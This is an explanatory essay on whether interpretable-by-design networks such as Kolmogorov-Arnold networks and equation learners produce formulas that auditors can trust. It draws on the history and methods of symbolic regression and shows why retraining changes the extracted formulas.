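# Do Interpretable-by-Design Architectures Deliver Auditable Models at Scale? The Evidence from Symbolic Regression

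## What auditable means and what symbolic regression is

A machine-learning model is interpretable by design when its builders constrain its structure, before or during training, so that people can read its parts. Ordinary neural networks lack such parts because they compute their answers from thousands to billions of numerical weights, each of which means almost nothing to a reader. Some researchers therefore build networks from recognisable pieces of mathematics. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), each connection carries a learnable function of one variable, and in an equation learner (EQL), the units are operations such as sine and multiplication. After training, a user or a program performs the symbolic readout, matching the learned pieces to named functions and composing them into one formula.

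The designers claim that people who can read a network's parts as formulas can also audit the function it has learned. *KAN* (2024), the paper that introduced the architecture, likens the plot of a trained network to a "brain" on which users can perform "surgery", meaning debugging. *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) applies the architecture to catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money when a specified disaster strikes. It presents the extracted formula as a surrogate that analysts can inspect for financial consistency and test against known properties of bond prices.

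Symbolic regression, the search for a mathematical expression that fits a dataset, provides a record against which to test this. It has produced formulas since the early 1990s, so its researchers have had time to learn when such formulas are correct and when they only look correct.

### What an audit requires

In an audit, someone other than the builder checks what a model computes, where it fails and whether it meets stated requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which sets out a scheme for assessing leading AI companies, calls for independent, expert auditors with deep access to information. A formula could be useful to such an auditor, but only if it agrees with the model that people actually use, stays the same when the model is retrained on the same data, can be checked by a person or a program, and covers the whole model.

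*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against explaining models after the fact, mainly because such explanations do not fully agree with the models they explain. An inherently interpretable model supplies its own explanation, while a black box is explained by a second model built to imitate it. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the black box, so the two must differ somewhere. An explanation that matches the black box on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and nothing indicates which cases those are.

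Auditing an imitation of a model is also not enough, because the imitation can match the model's outputs well while relying on different variables. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) defines an interpretable model as one whose predictions people can verify and audit without a secondary approximation.

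Auditability requires that retraining produce the same formula because, as Mahale (2026) writes in *Explanation Multiplicity*, "an audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion". The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. Mahale asked whether a popular kind of evidence could support such a filing, namely circuits, which are small parts of a network that are enough to perform a given task. Mahale analysed one fixed language model, GPT-2 small, on one task, varying only settings that published tools already use. Among the 7,561 analyses that yielded a statement about how the model works, 73.2% of pairs disagreed. The most common statement credited the model's early layers, and the second most common credited its late layers. Mahale would accept evidence for filing only if the most common statement reached a set share of all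 analyses, no lower than 80%, but it reached 41.1%.

Those numbers are for circuits and don't directly measure formulas, but they show how much an explanation of a network can change while the network stays the same. Retraining also changes the network itself, so an auditor who approved last month's formula may find different terms in this month's.

The work needed to check a formula depends on the kind of check. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates two senses of transparency that people often conflate. A person can simulate a model if they can work through every calculation from inputs to prediction in reasonable time. They can decompose it if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A sum of four hundred plain terms can be decomposed, but nobody would want to simulate it. Lipton denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees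 are inherently interpretable, because a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a readable part of a model can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) associates symbolic regression with simulation, because the search favours short expressions that a person can inspect directly. This may be too optimistic, since *Evolving Explanations* (2026) warns that even relatively small expressions can be hard for domain experts without a strong mathematical background. This difficulty can be measured. The survey behind *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested simulation with multiple-choice questions about a formula's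 output, and decomposition with questions about how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. Software can do some of the work by evaluating a very long formula at millions of points and looking for places where, for example, a price falls as the risk rises.

Coverage matters most for detecting what a model leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. They could see the omission in a transparent model, but not in a partial account of a model, because the variable might be in the part that the account doesn't describe. The same problem arises when a formula's inputs are the outputs of another network, because most of the model then lies outside the formula, even if the formula is short and exact.

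### Formulas as trees

Suppose each row of a table gives two measured variables, x₁ and x₂, and a target y. Linear regression assumes that y = a + b·x₁ + c·x₂ and looks for a, b and c. Symbolic regression also has to find the form of the equation, including whether x₂ enters through a sine or a square root, whether it is multiplied by x₁ or added to it, and which constants appear where.

That makes the space of candidates enormous. Udrescu and Tegmark (2020) point out in *AI Feynman* that the number of possible symbol strings grows exponentially with their length. Twenty symbols give about ten trillion strings of length ten, though many are not valid formulas. Allowing real-valued constants makes the set infinite.

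Programs usually store each candidate as a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. The formula 2.5·x₁ + sin(x₂) looks like this:

```
        +
       / \
      ×   sin
     / \    \
  2.5   x₁   x₂
```

To evaluate the tree, a program works upwards from the leaves. The expression size is the number of operators, variables and constants in the tree. This tree has three operators, two variables and one constant, so its size is six.

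Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, uses this count by default but lets users replace it, because simplicity depends on the reader. The dilogarithm, a special function used in particle physics, is familiar to particle physicists but very strange to someone who studies fluids. Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, describes a measure that multiplies the complexity of everything beneath an operator by a weight for that operator, so a sine inside an exponential can add far more to the total than a sine beside one. The same function can also have different sizes depending on how it is written. The parabola x·x + 2·x + 1 has size nine, but it has size seven when written as (x + 1)·(x + 1).

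### One generation of genetic programming

Most symbolic regression programs use genetic programming, which keeps a population of trees and improves it over many generations. PySR, Cranmer's open-source package, starts by default with forty populations of a thousand random expressions each, all of size three, such as 3.2 + x₁.

In each generation, the program measures how well each tree fits the data and then picks parents. It often does this by tournament, drawing a few trees at random and usually taking the one that fits best. Crossover then replaces a branch of one parent with a branch of another. If x₂·x₂ replaces the sine branch in the tree above, the child is 2.5·x₁ + x₂·x₂. Mutation makes a small local change, such as changing the plus sign to a multiplication sign. The child may well fit worse than both parents, and Aldeia reports that researchers still argue over whether crossover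 helps.

Constants need separate treatment. Early genetic programming drew them at random and relied on evolution to improve them, so good structures were lost. If the data follow 2.7·x₁ + sin(x₂), the tree above has the right form, but a worse form could beat it if its random constants happened to fit better. Modern programs therefore run a numerical optimiser on the constants during the search. PySR also simplifies its expressions, but only occasionally. Cranmer explains that simplifying can remove useful intermediate steps. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, so simplification would delete it, but one mutation could turn it into x·x − x·y, which may be a step towards the answer.

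Finally, the algorithm selects which trees survive. The classic rule is to discard the worst trees, but PySR discards the oldest, which helps keep the population from settling too soon on one kind of formula. Almost every step is partly random, from the starting trees to the tournament draws, so two runs on the same data may end with different formulas.

### How researchers score a formula

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the target that a model accounts for:

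R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is an observed value, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction and ȳ is the mean of the observed values. If the observations are 2, 4 and 6 and the predictions are 2, 4 and 5, the squared errors add up to 1 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 8, so R² is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. A perfect fit scores 1, and a model that always predicts the mean scores 0.

Recovery is a stricter measure. It means finding an expression algebraically equivalent to the one that generated the data, so researchers can test for it only when they know that expression. *ParFam* (2023) reports both the share of problems on which R² exceeds 0.999 and the share of equations recovered. Both measures follow SRBench, the field's standard benchmark, whose recovery test is a little looser than full equivalence. SRBench rounds the constants to three decimals, simplifies the expression and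 accepts it if it differs from the true one only by an added constant or a constant factor.

The gap between recovering an equation and matching its data can be wide even when the data are clean. On noiseless equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026) reports recovery of 74.1% by SRBench's rule, while 90.8% of the returned formulas agreed with the test data to within a billionth. It concludes that the symbolic test undercounts, and algebra software does sometimes fail to recognise that two forms of an equation are equivalent. But agreement on test rows shows only what a formula does in the range those rows cover, and an auditor will often care about inputs outside that range.

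Because smaller formulas are usually less accurate, many programs return a set of formulas instead of one. Suppose a program finds four formulas, of sizes 3, 6, 9 and 11, with R² of 0.80, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.98. It discards the formula of size 9 because the one of size 6 is both smaller and more accurate. The other three make up the Pareto front, the set of formulas for which no other formula is both smaller and more accurate.

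An analyst still has to choose one formula from the front. In *Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) say that analysts usually look for the "elbow", the point where any further cut in complexity makes the error jump. They object that this is a third rule of thumb, after the choice of error measure and complexity measure. Two competent analysts could choose different formulas from the same front.

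### A short history

In the 1970s and 1980s, before the name "symbolic regression" was in use, programs such as BACON rediscovered simple physical laws from idealised data. A 1990 Stanford report by Koza lists symbolic regression among the uses of genetic programming, and Koza's 1992 book made the method popular. It reached a wider public when *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) reported that a search had found physical invariants in measurements of a chaotic double pendulum. *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"* (Hillar and Sommer, 2012) disputed the claim that the search had assumed no physics. Schmidt and Lipson's software, Eureqa, was free at first and later became a commercial product. In 2020 Udrescu and Tegmark's AI Feynman found all 100 equations in a set from the Feynman lectures, where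 earlier software had found 71. Cranmer first released PySR in the same year and described it in full in 2023. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 methods, including EQL, and found that none dominated across all the datasets.

### Searching for a formula and reading one from a network

All the programs from Koza's to PySR search over formulas directly, and the formula they return is the model. As long as people use that formula itself, and its variables are plain measurements, it agrees with the model and covers all of it by construction. This includes AI Feynman, although it trains a neural network to fill in values between the data points so that it can test for symmetries and split a hard problem into easier ones. Once the program returns a formula, the user no longer needs the network.

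Training a KAN, by contrast, produces a network, and the formula comes afterwards. *KAN* justifies this by arguing that symbolic regression methods are "brittle and hard to debug", and that a network can still give something meaningful when the target has no symbolic form. But the user then has both a network and a formula. If the user keeps running the network, the formula is a description of it and can be wrong in the way Rudin warned. If the user runs the formula instead, the formula is the model, and the accuracy measured on the network does not establish the formula's accuracy.

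## How a trained network is turned into a formula

A symbolic readout requires someone to supply named functions, such as sine or square root. Designs differ in when this happens, and the later it happens, the more curve-fitting it takes to get from the network to its formula. The builders of an EQL put named functions into the network before training, so they can read the formula by copying out the remaining weights. Users of a KAN name its curves only after training. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, train a network made of a few separate modules and then run a full symbolic regression on each module.

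### Equation learners

Martius and Lampert (2016) introduced the equation learner (EQL) in *Extrapolation and learning equations*. The review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) calls the paper probably the first to learn equations with this kind of neural network. Martius and Lampert had in mind machines such as robot arms, which may move faster or further than they did in the training data. An ordinary network can fit the training range and fail badly beyond it, while the right formula holds in both.

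Each layer of an EQL first forms weighted sums of its inputs:

z = W·y + b

Here y holds the previous layer's outputs, W the weights and b a set of constants. The sums then pass through units, which in an ordinary network usually all apply the same fixed curve. In an EQL, some units apply a sine, a cosine or a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve), some leave the value unchanged, and some multiply two sums together. The last layer is a plain weighted sum. Martius and Lampert left out square roots and logarithms, which are undefined for negative inputs.

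Before training, every unit feeds into every sum in the next layer, and the written formula would be hopelessly long. Training therefore minimises the prediction error plus a penalty:

mean squared error + λ·Σ|w|

The penalty grows with the absolute size of every weight w, at a rate set by λ, and drives many weights to zero. But weights that reach zero early tend to get stuck there, and the remaining weights end up too small because training balances accuracy against the penalty. Martius and Lampert therefore leave the penalty off for the first quarter of training, turn it on until 95% of the way through, and then turn it off. In this last phase, they hold weights with absolute values below 0.001 at zero while the others settle at the values that fit best.

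The readout is then simple substitution. In one test, the data came from a pendulum with angle x₁ and angular velocity x₂, and the two targets were x₂/9.81 and −sin(x₁). From 1,000 slightly noisy points, the network learned 0.103·x₂ (1/9.81 is about 0.102) and sin(−x₁). No one had to identify a learned curve as a known function. The formula computes the same function as the network, except that Martius and Lampert omit weights below 0.01 when they write it down.

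The formula extracted from a trained network describes the network accurately, but an auditor can't assume that it also describes the system the network models. Runs with different settings produce different candidates, and Martius and Lampert choose one by ranking them on error and on the number of active units. One of their test functions contained the product x₂·cos(2πx₁ + π/4), which should need two hidden layers, but the chosen network had only one. It approximated the product by adding a sine and a cosine, each with 0.41·x₂ in its argument, which works well as long as x₂ stays between −2 and 2. The true formula needs at least six active units and the approximation needs five, so ranking by active units favoured the approximation. On another function, nine out of ten runs ended in an approximation that diverged from the true function outside the training range. The right formula appeared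 reliably only after Martius and Lampert removed cosine from the available units.

The first EQL also had no division, which many physical equations need. Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018), in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, added division units to the last layer. Division can wreck training because a/b grows without bound as b approaches zero. They reasoned that natural quantities do not become infinite, so real data never have a zero denominator and positive denominators are enough. Their unit returns a/b when b is above a threshold θ. Otherwise it returns zero and adds a penalty of θ − b. The threshold starts at 1 and shrinks during training. Every fifty passes through the data, an extra pass on unlabelled inputs from outside the training range penalises denominators below θ and implausibly large outputs.

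Sahoo and colleagues also found a better way to choose among more than a hundred candidate networks. About forty labelled points from outside the training range were enough to identify the right one. Once they had those points, counting active units made the choice worse.

### What the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem guarantees

A KAN needs no list of functions during training. Its inspiration is a theorem from the 1950s by the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which holds for every continuous function of n variables on a bounded domain:

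f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) ), with q running from 1 to 2n + 1 and p from 1 to n

Every φ and every Φ takes a single number, so addition is the only operation that combines variables. For example, the product of two positive numbers can be written as x·y = exp(log x + log y). For two variables, the theorem uses ten inner functions and five outer ones. This form is appealing for interpretability because anyone can plot a function of one variable and look at it.

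The theorem guarantees that such functions exist and that the equation is exact, but not that the functions are smooth. The inner functions can be extremely rough, even fractal, in which case a network may be unable to learn them and no short expression would describe them. Girosi and Poggio argued in 1989 that this makes the theorem irrelevant to learning, and *KAN* reports that the field came to regard it as sound but useless. The theorem also gives no method for finding the functions from data, and it covers only networks with a single hidden layer of 2n + 1 nodes.

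*KAN* replies that most functions in science are smooth and combine a few simple steps, so a deeper network may represent them with smooth pieces. It proves that if a smooth representation exists, the approximation error shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the number of variables, although the constant multiplying that rate does. The proof does not show that such a representation exists for a given dataset.

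The conference version of *KAN* shows what happened in one case when the condition failed. The target was exp(½(sin(π(x₁² + x₂²)) + sin(π(x₃² + x₄²)))). A network with three layers of edge functions learned smooth curves. A network with two layers and nine hidden nodes, the shape that the theorem prescribes for four variables, learned wildly oscillating curves on some edges and began to overfit.

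### Inside a KAN

Each node in a KAN adds up the values that reach it, and each value has first passed through its own edge function:

x_{l+1, j} = Σ_i φ_{l, j, i}(x_{l, i})

Here x_{l, i} is the value at node i of layer l, and φ_{l, j, i} is the edge function from that node to node j of the next layer. Every edge function has two parts:

φ(x) = w_b · x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) + w_s · Σ_i c_i B_i(x)

The first part is a fixed base curve, nearly flat on the left and rising on the right. The second is a spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces (usually cubic) that join smoothly. Each B_i is a bump that covers only a few neighbouring intervals, so changing its coefficient c_i reshapes the curve only there. Training adjusts the coefficients and the two weights, w_b and w_s.

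Liu and colleagues also tried putting learnable curves on the nodes and keeping ordinary weights on the edges. The results were much harder to read on the same toy problems, and they suspect this is because the weights leave too much freedom.

As in an EQL, a penalty helps remove the parts of the network that aren't needed. The size of an edge function is its average absolute output over the data. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the sum of the sizes of all edge functions and the entropies of all layers. If p is an edge's share of its layer's total size, the layer's entropy is −Σ p·log p. This is zero when one edge has the entire share and log 4, about 1.39, when four edges have equal shares. Liu and colleagues found many duplicate functions in the network when they trained it without the entropy term. After training, pruning keeps only the nodes whose largest incoming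 and largest outgoing edges both exceed 0.01 in size.

A large edge can be unimportant, because it may lead to a part of the network that contributes nothing. *KAN 2.0* (2024), the follow-up paper, therefore scores edges by working backwards from the output. In the function (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², all four variables matter equally. The new scores were equal, whereas the old ones made x₃ and x₄ look more important. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) uses adjustable gates to learn during training which parts to switch off.

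What survives is a small network of unnamed curves. To name one, a program records the edge's inputs and outputs and goes through a library of candidates such as sine, square and exponential. For each candidate g, it looks for four constants that make

φ(x) ≈ a·g(bx + c) + d

It searches a grid of values for b and c, finds a and d by linear regression, and ranks the candidates by how well they match. The user can pick one from the list or let the program take the best match on every edge. The constants are necessary because a sine learned by a network may be shifted or scaled relative to sin(x).

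*SW-KAN* (2026), which proposes a different family of edge functions, repeats the common claim that this makes KANs interpretable "rather than merely post-hoc explainable". The claim is fair for the plotted curves but overstated for the named functions, because a program fits those to the curves afterwards. Each edge needs its own fit, and an error on an early edge passes through all the later ones.

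### From data to exp(sin(πx) + y²)

*KAN* works through this function with an imaginary user, Alice, who has samples of x, y and the output but doesn't know the formula. She begins with a network of two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output (2–5–1).

| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training with the penalty | The samples and a 2–5–1 network with 15 edge functions | The same network, with four of the five hidden nodes apparently useless |
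| Pruning | The 2–5–1 network | A 2–1–1 network with three edge functions, all still splines |
| Matching | Three splines and a library | A sine for x, a square for y and an exponential for their sum, each with four constants |
| Further training | Twelve constants | Better constants, with an error near the limit of the computer's precision |
| Composition | Three named functions | 1.0·exp(1.0·y² + 1.0·sin(3.14·x)) |

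The third step needs the constants because a network can scale and shift a hidden node's value and then reverse the change on the next edge. Suppose the hidden node had learned 2·sin(πx) + 2·y² + 1 and the last edge had learned exp((z − 1)/2), where z is the hidden node's value. The network would still compute exp(sin(πx) + y²), and the constants would account for the scaling by 2 and the shift by 1.

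The fourth step is the only one that tests the formula. If Alice had chosen a wrong function, the error would have stopped falling well before the limit of precision. This test works here because the data contain no noise and the right functions are in the library. With real measurements, the error stops falling at the noise level, so a wrong formula can pass. Even in this example, an unlucky random start can leave a larger network than necessary.

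A correct readout can also be hard to recognise. For the relativistic sum of two velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv), Liu and colleagues needed five layers when they designed a network by hand, but pruning produced one with two. They explain in hindsight that velocities can be converted into rapidities, which add, so the formula can be written as tanh(artanh u + artanh v). A physicist may welcome this form, but a reader who expects the fraction has to do some algebra to see that the two are equal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such compression may make interpretation "subtle".

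Multiplication is a more common case of the same problem. A KAN that has only addition nodes learns x·y through squares, for example ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and *KAN 2.0* concedes that this is "far from obvious" from the diagram. It therefore adds nodes that multiply their inputs. With one such node, the network learns x·y using only straight lines on its edges. The new nodes have no adjustable parameters, so the penalty works as before. *SINDy-KANs* (2026), which uses KANs to find equations of motion, adds multiplication nodes for the same reason.

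A single edge can also learn a function that no library entry matches. When *KAN 2.0* applied the method to a particle moving near the speed of light, one edge learned the kinetic energy 1/√(1 − v²) − 1. The search failed because it tries only simple functions, and this one is a composition of several. *KAN 2.0* remedied this by assuming that the edge's first step was a square and then training a second small KAN on that edge alone.

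### Knots and electrons

*KAN* offers two larger demonstrations of interpretability, from mathematics and physics. The first concerns the signature of a knot, an even number that stays the same however the knot is deformed. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind trained a network with about 300,000 parameters to predict the signature from 17 other properties of the knot. It was right 78.0% of the time, and mathematicians used clues from it to prove a new theorem. Liu and colleagues reached 81.6% with a 17–1–14 KAN of about 200 parameters. After they released the paper, a group at Georgia Tech reached 80% with an ordinary network of only 60 parameters, so the problem was easier than it had seemed.

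The KAN's diagram showed that the signature depends mainly on μ_r, the real part of a geometric quantity called the meridional translation, and slightly on its imaginary part μ_i and the longitudinal translation λ. DeepMind's analysis had ranked μ_i as the most important variable. Liu and colleagues tested this by training on one variable at a time, and got 65.0% accuracy with μ_r and 43.8% with μ_i. They then looked for a formula for the signature in the three variables.

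| Origin of the formula | What people supplied | Result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | The whole formula | λμ_r/(μ_r² + μ_i²) | 83.1% |
| 3–1 KAN | The three variables | A sum of one-variable terms | 62.6% |
| 3–1–1 KAN | The three variables | A tangent of nested exponentials | 71.9% |
| 3–2–1 KAN | The three variables | Nested exponentials, sines, tangents and an arctangent | 84.0% |
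| 3–2–1 KAN | Also the assumption that the answer is a ratio of polynomials | 4.76λμ_r/(3.09μ_i + 6.05μ_r² + 3.54μ_i²) | 82.8% |
| Two 3–1 KANs | Also the decision to divide one by the other | A ratio without μ_i | 77.8% |

The formulas that resemble the mathematicians' result appeared only after people who already knew the answer was a ratio had imposed one. The most accurate automatic formula agrees almost perfectly with the mathematicians' formula (r² = 0.997), but nobody would guess that from reading it. Liu and colleagues also trained 200 networks to look for relations among all 18 properties without naming a target. The networks fell into three groups, each corresponding to a relation that mathematicians already knew, and one of these relations was true by definition. Liu and colleagues write that they "have not discovered anything new yet".

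The physics demonstration concerns Anderson localization, in which disorder in a material traps electrons. In some models, a boundary called the mobility edge separates trapped states from states that spread out. Liu and colleagues generated data from three models with known mobility edges and had Alice look for those edges.

She steered heavily. For the first model she used a 2–1 KAN, fixed the final function as a sigmoid and made one of the two edges a straight line, which left a single curve to learn. For the second she trained a 4–2–1–1 KAN, saw that nearly all the curves looked straight or quadratic, and restricted the library to those two. The resulting formula classified 99.0% of states correctly:

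1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0

The true boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the energy and α and λ describe the material. Liu and colleagues suggest that Alice could approximate it by dropping the small terms and rounding the coefficients. Dividing by 21.06 and dropping the small terms gives αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 = 0. The coefficient of λ rounds to 2, but the constant rounds to −3, not −2.

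The third model, whose boundary is E + exp(p) − λ·cosh(p) = 0, was harder. A 4–2–1–1 KAN reached only about 75% accuracy, so Alice moved to a 4–3–1–1 network, which reached 98.4%. Automatic extraction gave a formula that was 97.1% accurate but full of nested sines, arctangents and exponentials. She then pruned the network and set most of the functions to straight lines or squares by hand. Guessing that p enters through cosh gave a formula with about 97% accuracy, and using another square instead gave one with 95.4%. Neither of these two formulas matches the form of the true one, although the first correctly includes cosh.

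These cases show that a person who knows roughly what to expect can use a KAN to test guesses quickly. They are weaker evidence that the readout would inform an auditor without those expectations, since Alice is fictional and the people who wrote her story knew the answers. *KAN 2.0* calls the original idea of interpretability "somewhat narrow" because it meant little besides extracting formulas. It argues that in chemistry and biology, knowing which variables matter and how they group together may be enough. An auditor could often use this knowledge too, for example to confirm that a prediction ignores a forbidden variable.

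### Graph networks with narrow messages

Cranmer and colleagues use a graph network, which represents objects as nodes and their interactions as links. Its modules are ordinary neural networks, which don't need a readable function on every connection. One module takes two linked objects and computes a message, which is a list of numbers. The network adds up the messages that reach each object, and a second module turns the total into a prediction, such as the object's acceleration. An optional third module computes a property of the whole system.

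The structure copies Newtonian mechanics, in which the forces on a body add up and the total determines its acceleration. If each message had as many components as space has dimensions, the messages might turn out to be the forces. Cranmer and colleagues compared several ways of training on simulations of four or eight particles. One network could send 100 numbers per message, another only two or three, and another 100 but with a penalty on their size, like the penalty on weights in an EQL.

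They then checked how well a linear combination of the true force components explained the largest message components. With 100 unpenalised numbers per message, R² never exceeded 0.04. With two or three numbers, it was at least 0.947 in every simulation they tabulated. With the penalty, R² was at least 0.977 for springs and gravity-like forces, but only 0.004 for electric charges in two dimensions and 0.002 in three. A narrow message is therefore much easier to interpret, but adding a penalty doesn't always make the message correspond to the true forces.

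For the readout, they recorded a module's inputs and outputs and gave them to Schmidt and Lipson's Eureqa. From the candidates it returned, they took the formula with the steepest drop in the logarithm of the error for each unit of added complexity. They put the formulas back in place of the modules and fitted the constants to the original data again, so that small errors from separate fits would not pile up. For springs in two dimensions, the message came out as roughly

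(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)·(1 − 1/r)

where Δx and Δy are the displacements between two particles and r is the distance. It vanishes at r = 1, the length at which the simulated springs are at rest. The mixture of Δx and Δy is harmless, because the second module can undo it, but a reader has to know that before recognising a force. Cranmer and colleagues report that the extraction does not always succeed.

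Splitting the network also makes the search feasible. If each of two modules has a billion possible formulas, searching both at once means considering a billion times a billion combinations, while searching them separately means considering only two billion formulas. But someone must know in advance how the problem divides, and the method has no step that tests that choice directly.

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem without a known answer. They used a simulation of 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos, to predict how dense each halo's surroundings are. The trained network's messages seemed to contain one informative number, and the readout gave a new formula that sums over neighbouring halos according to their mass and distance. Its average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula scientists had designed by hand.

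They then repeated the work without the densest fifth of the halos and obtained a formula of the same form. On the halos used for training, the network had an average error of 0.0634 and the formula 0.0811. On the excluded dense halos, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's only to 0.0892. The formula predicted these halos better because it did not reproduce what the network had learned. An auditor who read the formula as a description of the network would have missed that the network's error more than doubles on dense halos.

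## Why retraining changes the formula read from a network

Two people can train a KAN on the same data, get networks that are both exactly right, and still read different formulas from them. Training adjusts the edge functions until their combined output fits the data, but many sets of edge functions produce the same output. The set a network learns depends on its random starting values, its size and the training penalty. Some of the resulting differences are only notational, but others would lead two auditors to describe the same function differently.

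### Three exact networks for one product

A KAN that has only addition nodes can compute x·y exactly through logarithms or through different combinations of squares:

| Formula | What the hidden nodes compute | Value at x = 3, y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 | x + y and x − y | (25 − 1)/4 = 6 |
| ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2 | x + y and x² + y² | (25 − 9 − 4)/2 = 6 |
| exp(ln x + ln y), for positive inputs | ln x + ln y | exp(1.099 + 0.693) = 6.00 |

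*Gaussian Process Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) remarks that KANs can recover the exact formula of a known function and sometimes find an alternative one.

All three networks multiply correctly, but their plots look different. In the network for (x + y)² − (x − y)², every edge leaving an input is a straight line. In the network that subtracts x² and y², one of the edges leaving x is a parabola, and the next edge flips it upside down. Someone looking only at that branch would conclude that the output falls as x grows, although x·y rises with x whenever y is positive. The logarithmic network is undefined when x is zero, while the other two correctly return zero.

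The squares also come in endless versions. For any a and b other than zero,

x·y = ((ax + by)² − (ax − by)²)/(4ab)

With a = 2 and b = 1, the hidden nodes compute 2x + y and 2x − y. At x = 3 and y = 2, these equal 8 and 4, and the network outputs (8² − 4²)/8 = 6. Someone reading this network might think x matters twice as much as y.

### How far the data determine the curves

Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, prove how much the curves in a KAN with one hidden layer can still vary without changing the network's output. Each hidden node adds up several inner curves and passes the total through an outer curve. Shifting or scaling that total leaves the output unchanged if the outer curve undoes the change, as in the readout of exp(sin(πx) + y²). Centering removes the shifts by requiring every inner curve to average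 zero over its range and every outer curve to average zero over the values that reach it.

Centering leaves the order of the hidden nodes open, and Liu, Chatzi and Lai show that it also leaves their scaling open, including scaling by −1. In exp(ln x + ln y), for example, the two logarithms can become −ln x and −ln y if the outer curve falls instead of rising.

If the function has only one input, many more pairs of inner and outer curves can produce it. The network can apply any strictly increasing or decreasing function to the inner curve and undo it in the outer curve. For inputs between 0 and 1, for example, the network can represent x⁴ with a square in both curves, or with a straight line in the inner curve and a fourth power in the outer curve.

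Two hidden nodes can also split a curve between them when both outer curves are straight lines. For example, one node could carry sin x and the other x² − sin x, up to constants. Their sum is x², but a plot of either node shows a sine wave that is not part of the function.

In one case, however, the function a network computes determines its inner curves almost completely. Suppose the network has a single hidden node, at least two of its inner curves are not constant, all curves are continuous, and the outer curve always rises or always falls. Then any other network of this kind that computes the same function has the same inner curves, apart from one common factor and a constant added to each. Centering the inner curves removes the constants, and fixing their overall size leaves only the sign undecided. For positive inputs bounded away from zero, such a KAN can therefore compute x·y only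 through logarithms.

The guarantee doesn't cover most trained KANs, because they have more than one hidden node. Liu, Chatzi and Lai leave that case open, but two nodes are already enough to lose uniqueness. The product xy can be computed from the squares of x + y and x − y, or from the squares of 2x + y and 2x − y, and rescaling a whole node cannot turn one pair into the other.

More data will not necessarily help. If the true function has the KAN form and its curves are smooth enough to have r derivatives, the expected squared error of the best-fitting KAN shrinks with the number of data points n at least as fast as

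(log n / n)^(2r/(2r + 1))

up to a constant factor. With r = 2, ten times as much data cuts this bound to roughly a sixth, ignoring the logarithm. But the individual curves need not settle down. The best fit to a slightly larger dataset may have the opposite sign inside a node, and the next one may flip it back, while the predictions keep improving. Even a spline with enough pieces to draw the true curve does not ensure that the fitted network draws it.

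Shifts, rescalings and sign flips are harmless as long as a reader follows each node from its inputs to its output, and a program can remove them by fixing every node's average, size and sign. The other freedoms are more serious. They change which functions appear in the plots and how important a variable looks, and no standard choice of scale removes them.

### When algebra removes the difference

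When the symbolic forms are exact, auditors don't need to read the edges separately. They can compose the edges into one formula and simplify it, which removes the differences. Both formulas made of squares multiply out to x·y, and the logarithmic formula also simplifies to x·y once x and y are declared positive in the software.

Trained networks are only approximately right, however, and algebra preserves their errors. Suppose one network has learned

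0.26·(x + y)² − 0.25·(x − y)²

and another has learned exp(1.01·ln x + 0.99·ln y). The first simplifies to 1.02·x·y + 0.01·x² + 0.01·y², and the second to x^1.01·y^0.99. At x = 3 and y = 2 they give 6.25 and 6.02, so both are close to 6. At x = 300 and y = 2, where the product is 600, they give about 1,512 and 631. No algebraic rule turns one of these formulas into the other, because they are now different functions that happen to agree on a limited range.

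An auditor could recover x·y from both by rounding the coefficients, as with the mobility edges, but would have to decide that the 0.01·x² term is an error and not a small real effect.

Formulas from different training runs differ more when the readout assigns the wrong function to an edge. For example, cos x and 1 − x²/2 differ by less than 0.003 between −0.5 and 0.5, so the readout can mistake one for the other. If it labels such an edge a cosine in one run and a square in the next, simplifying the composed formulas won't make them match.

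### Choosing functions inside the whole network

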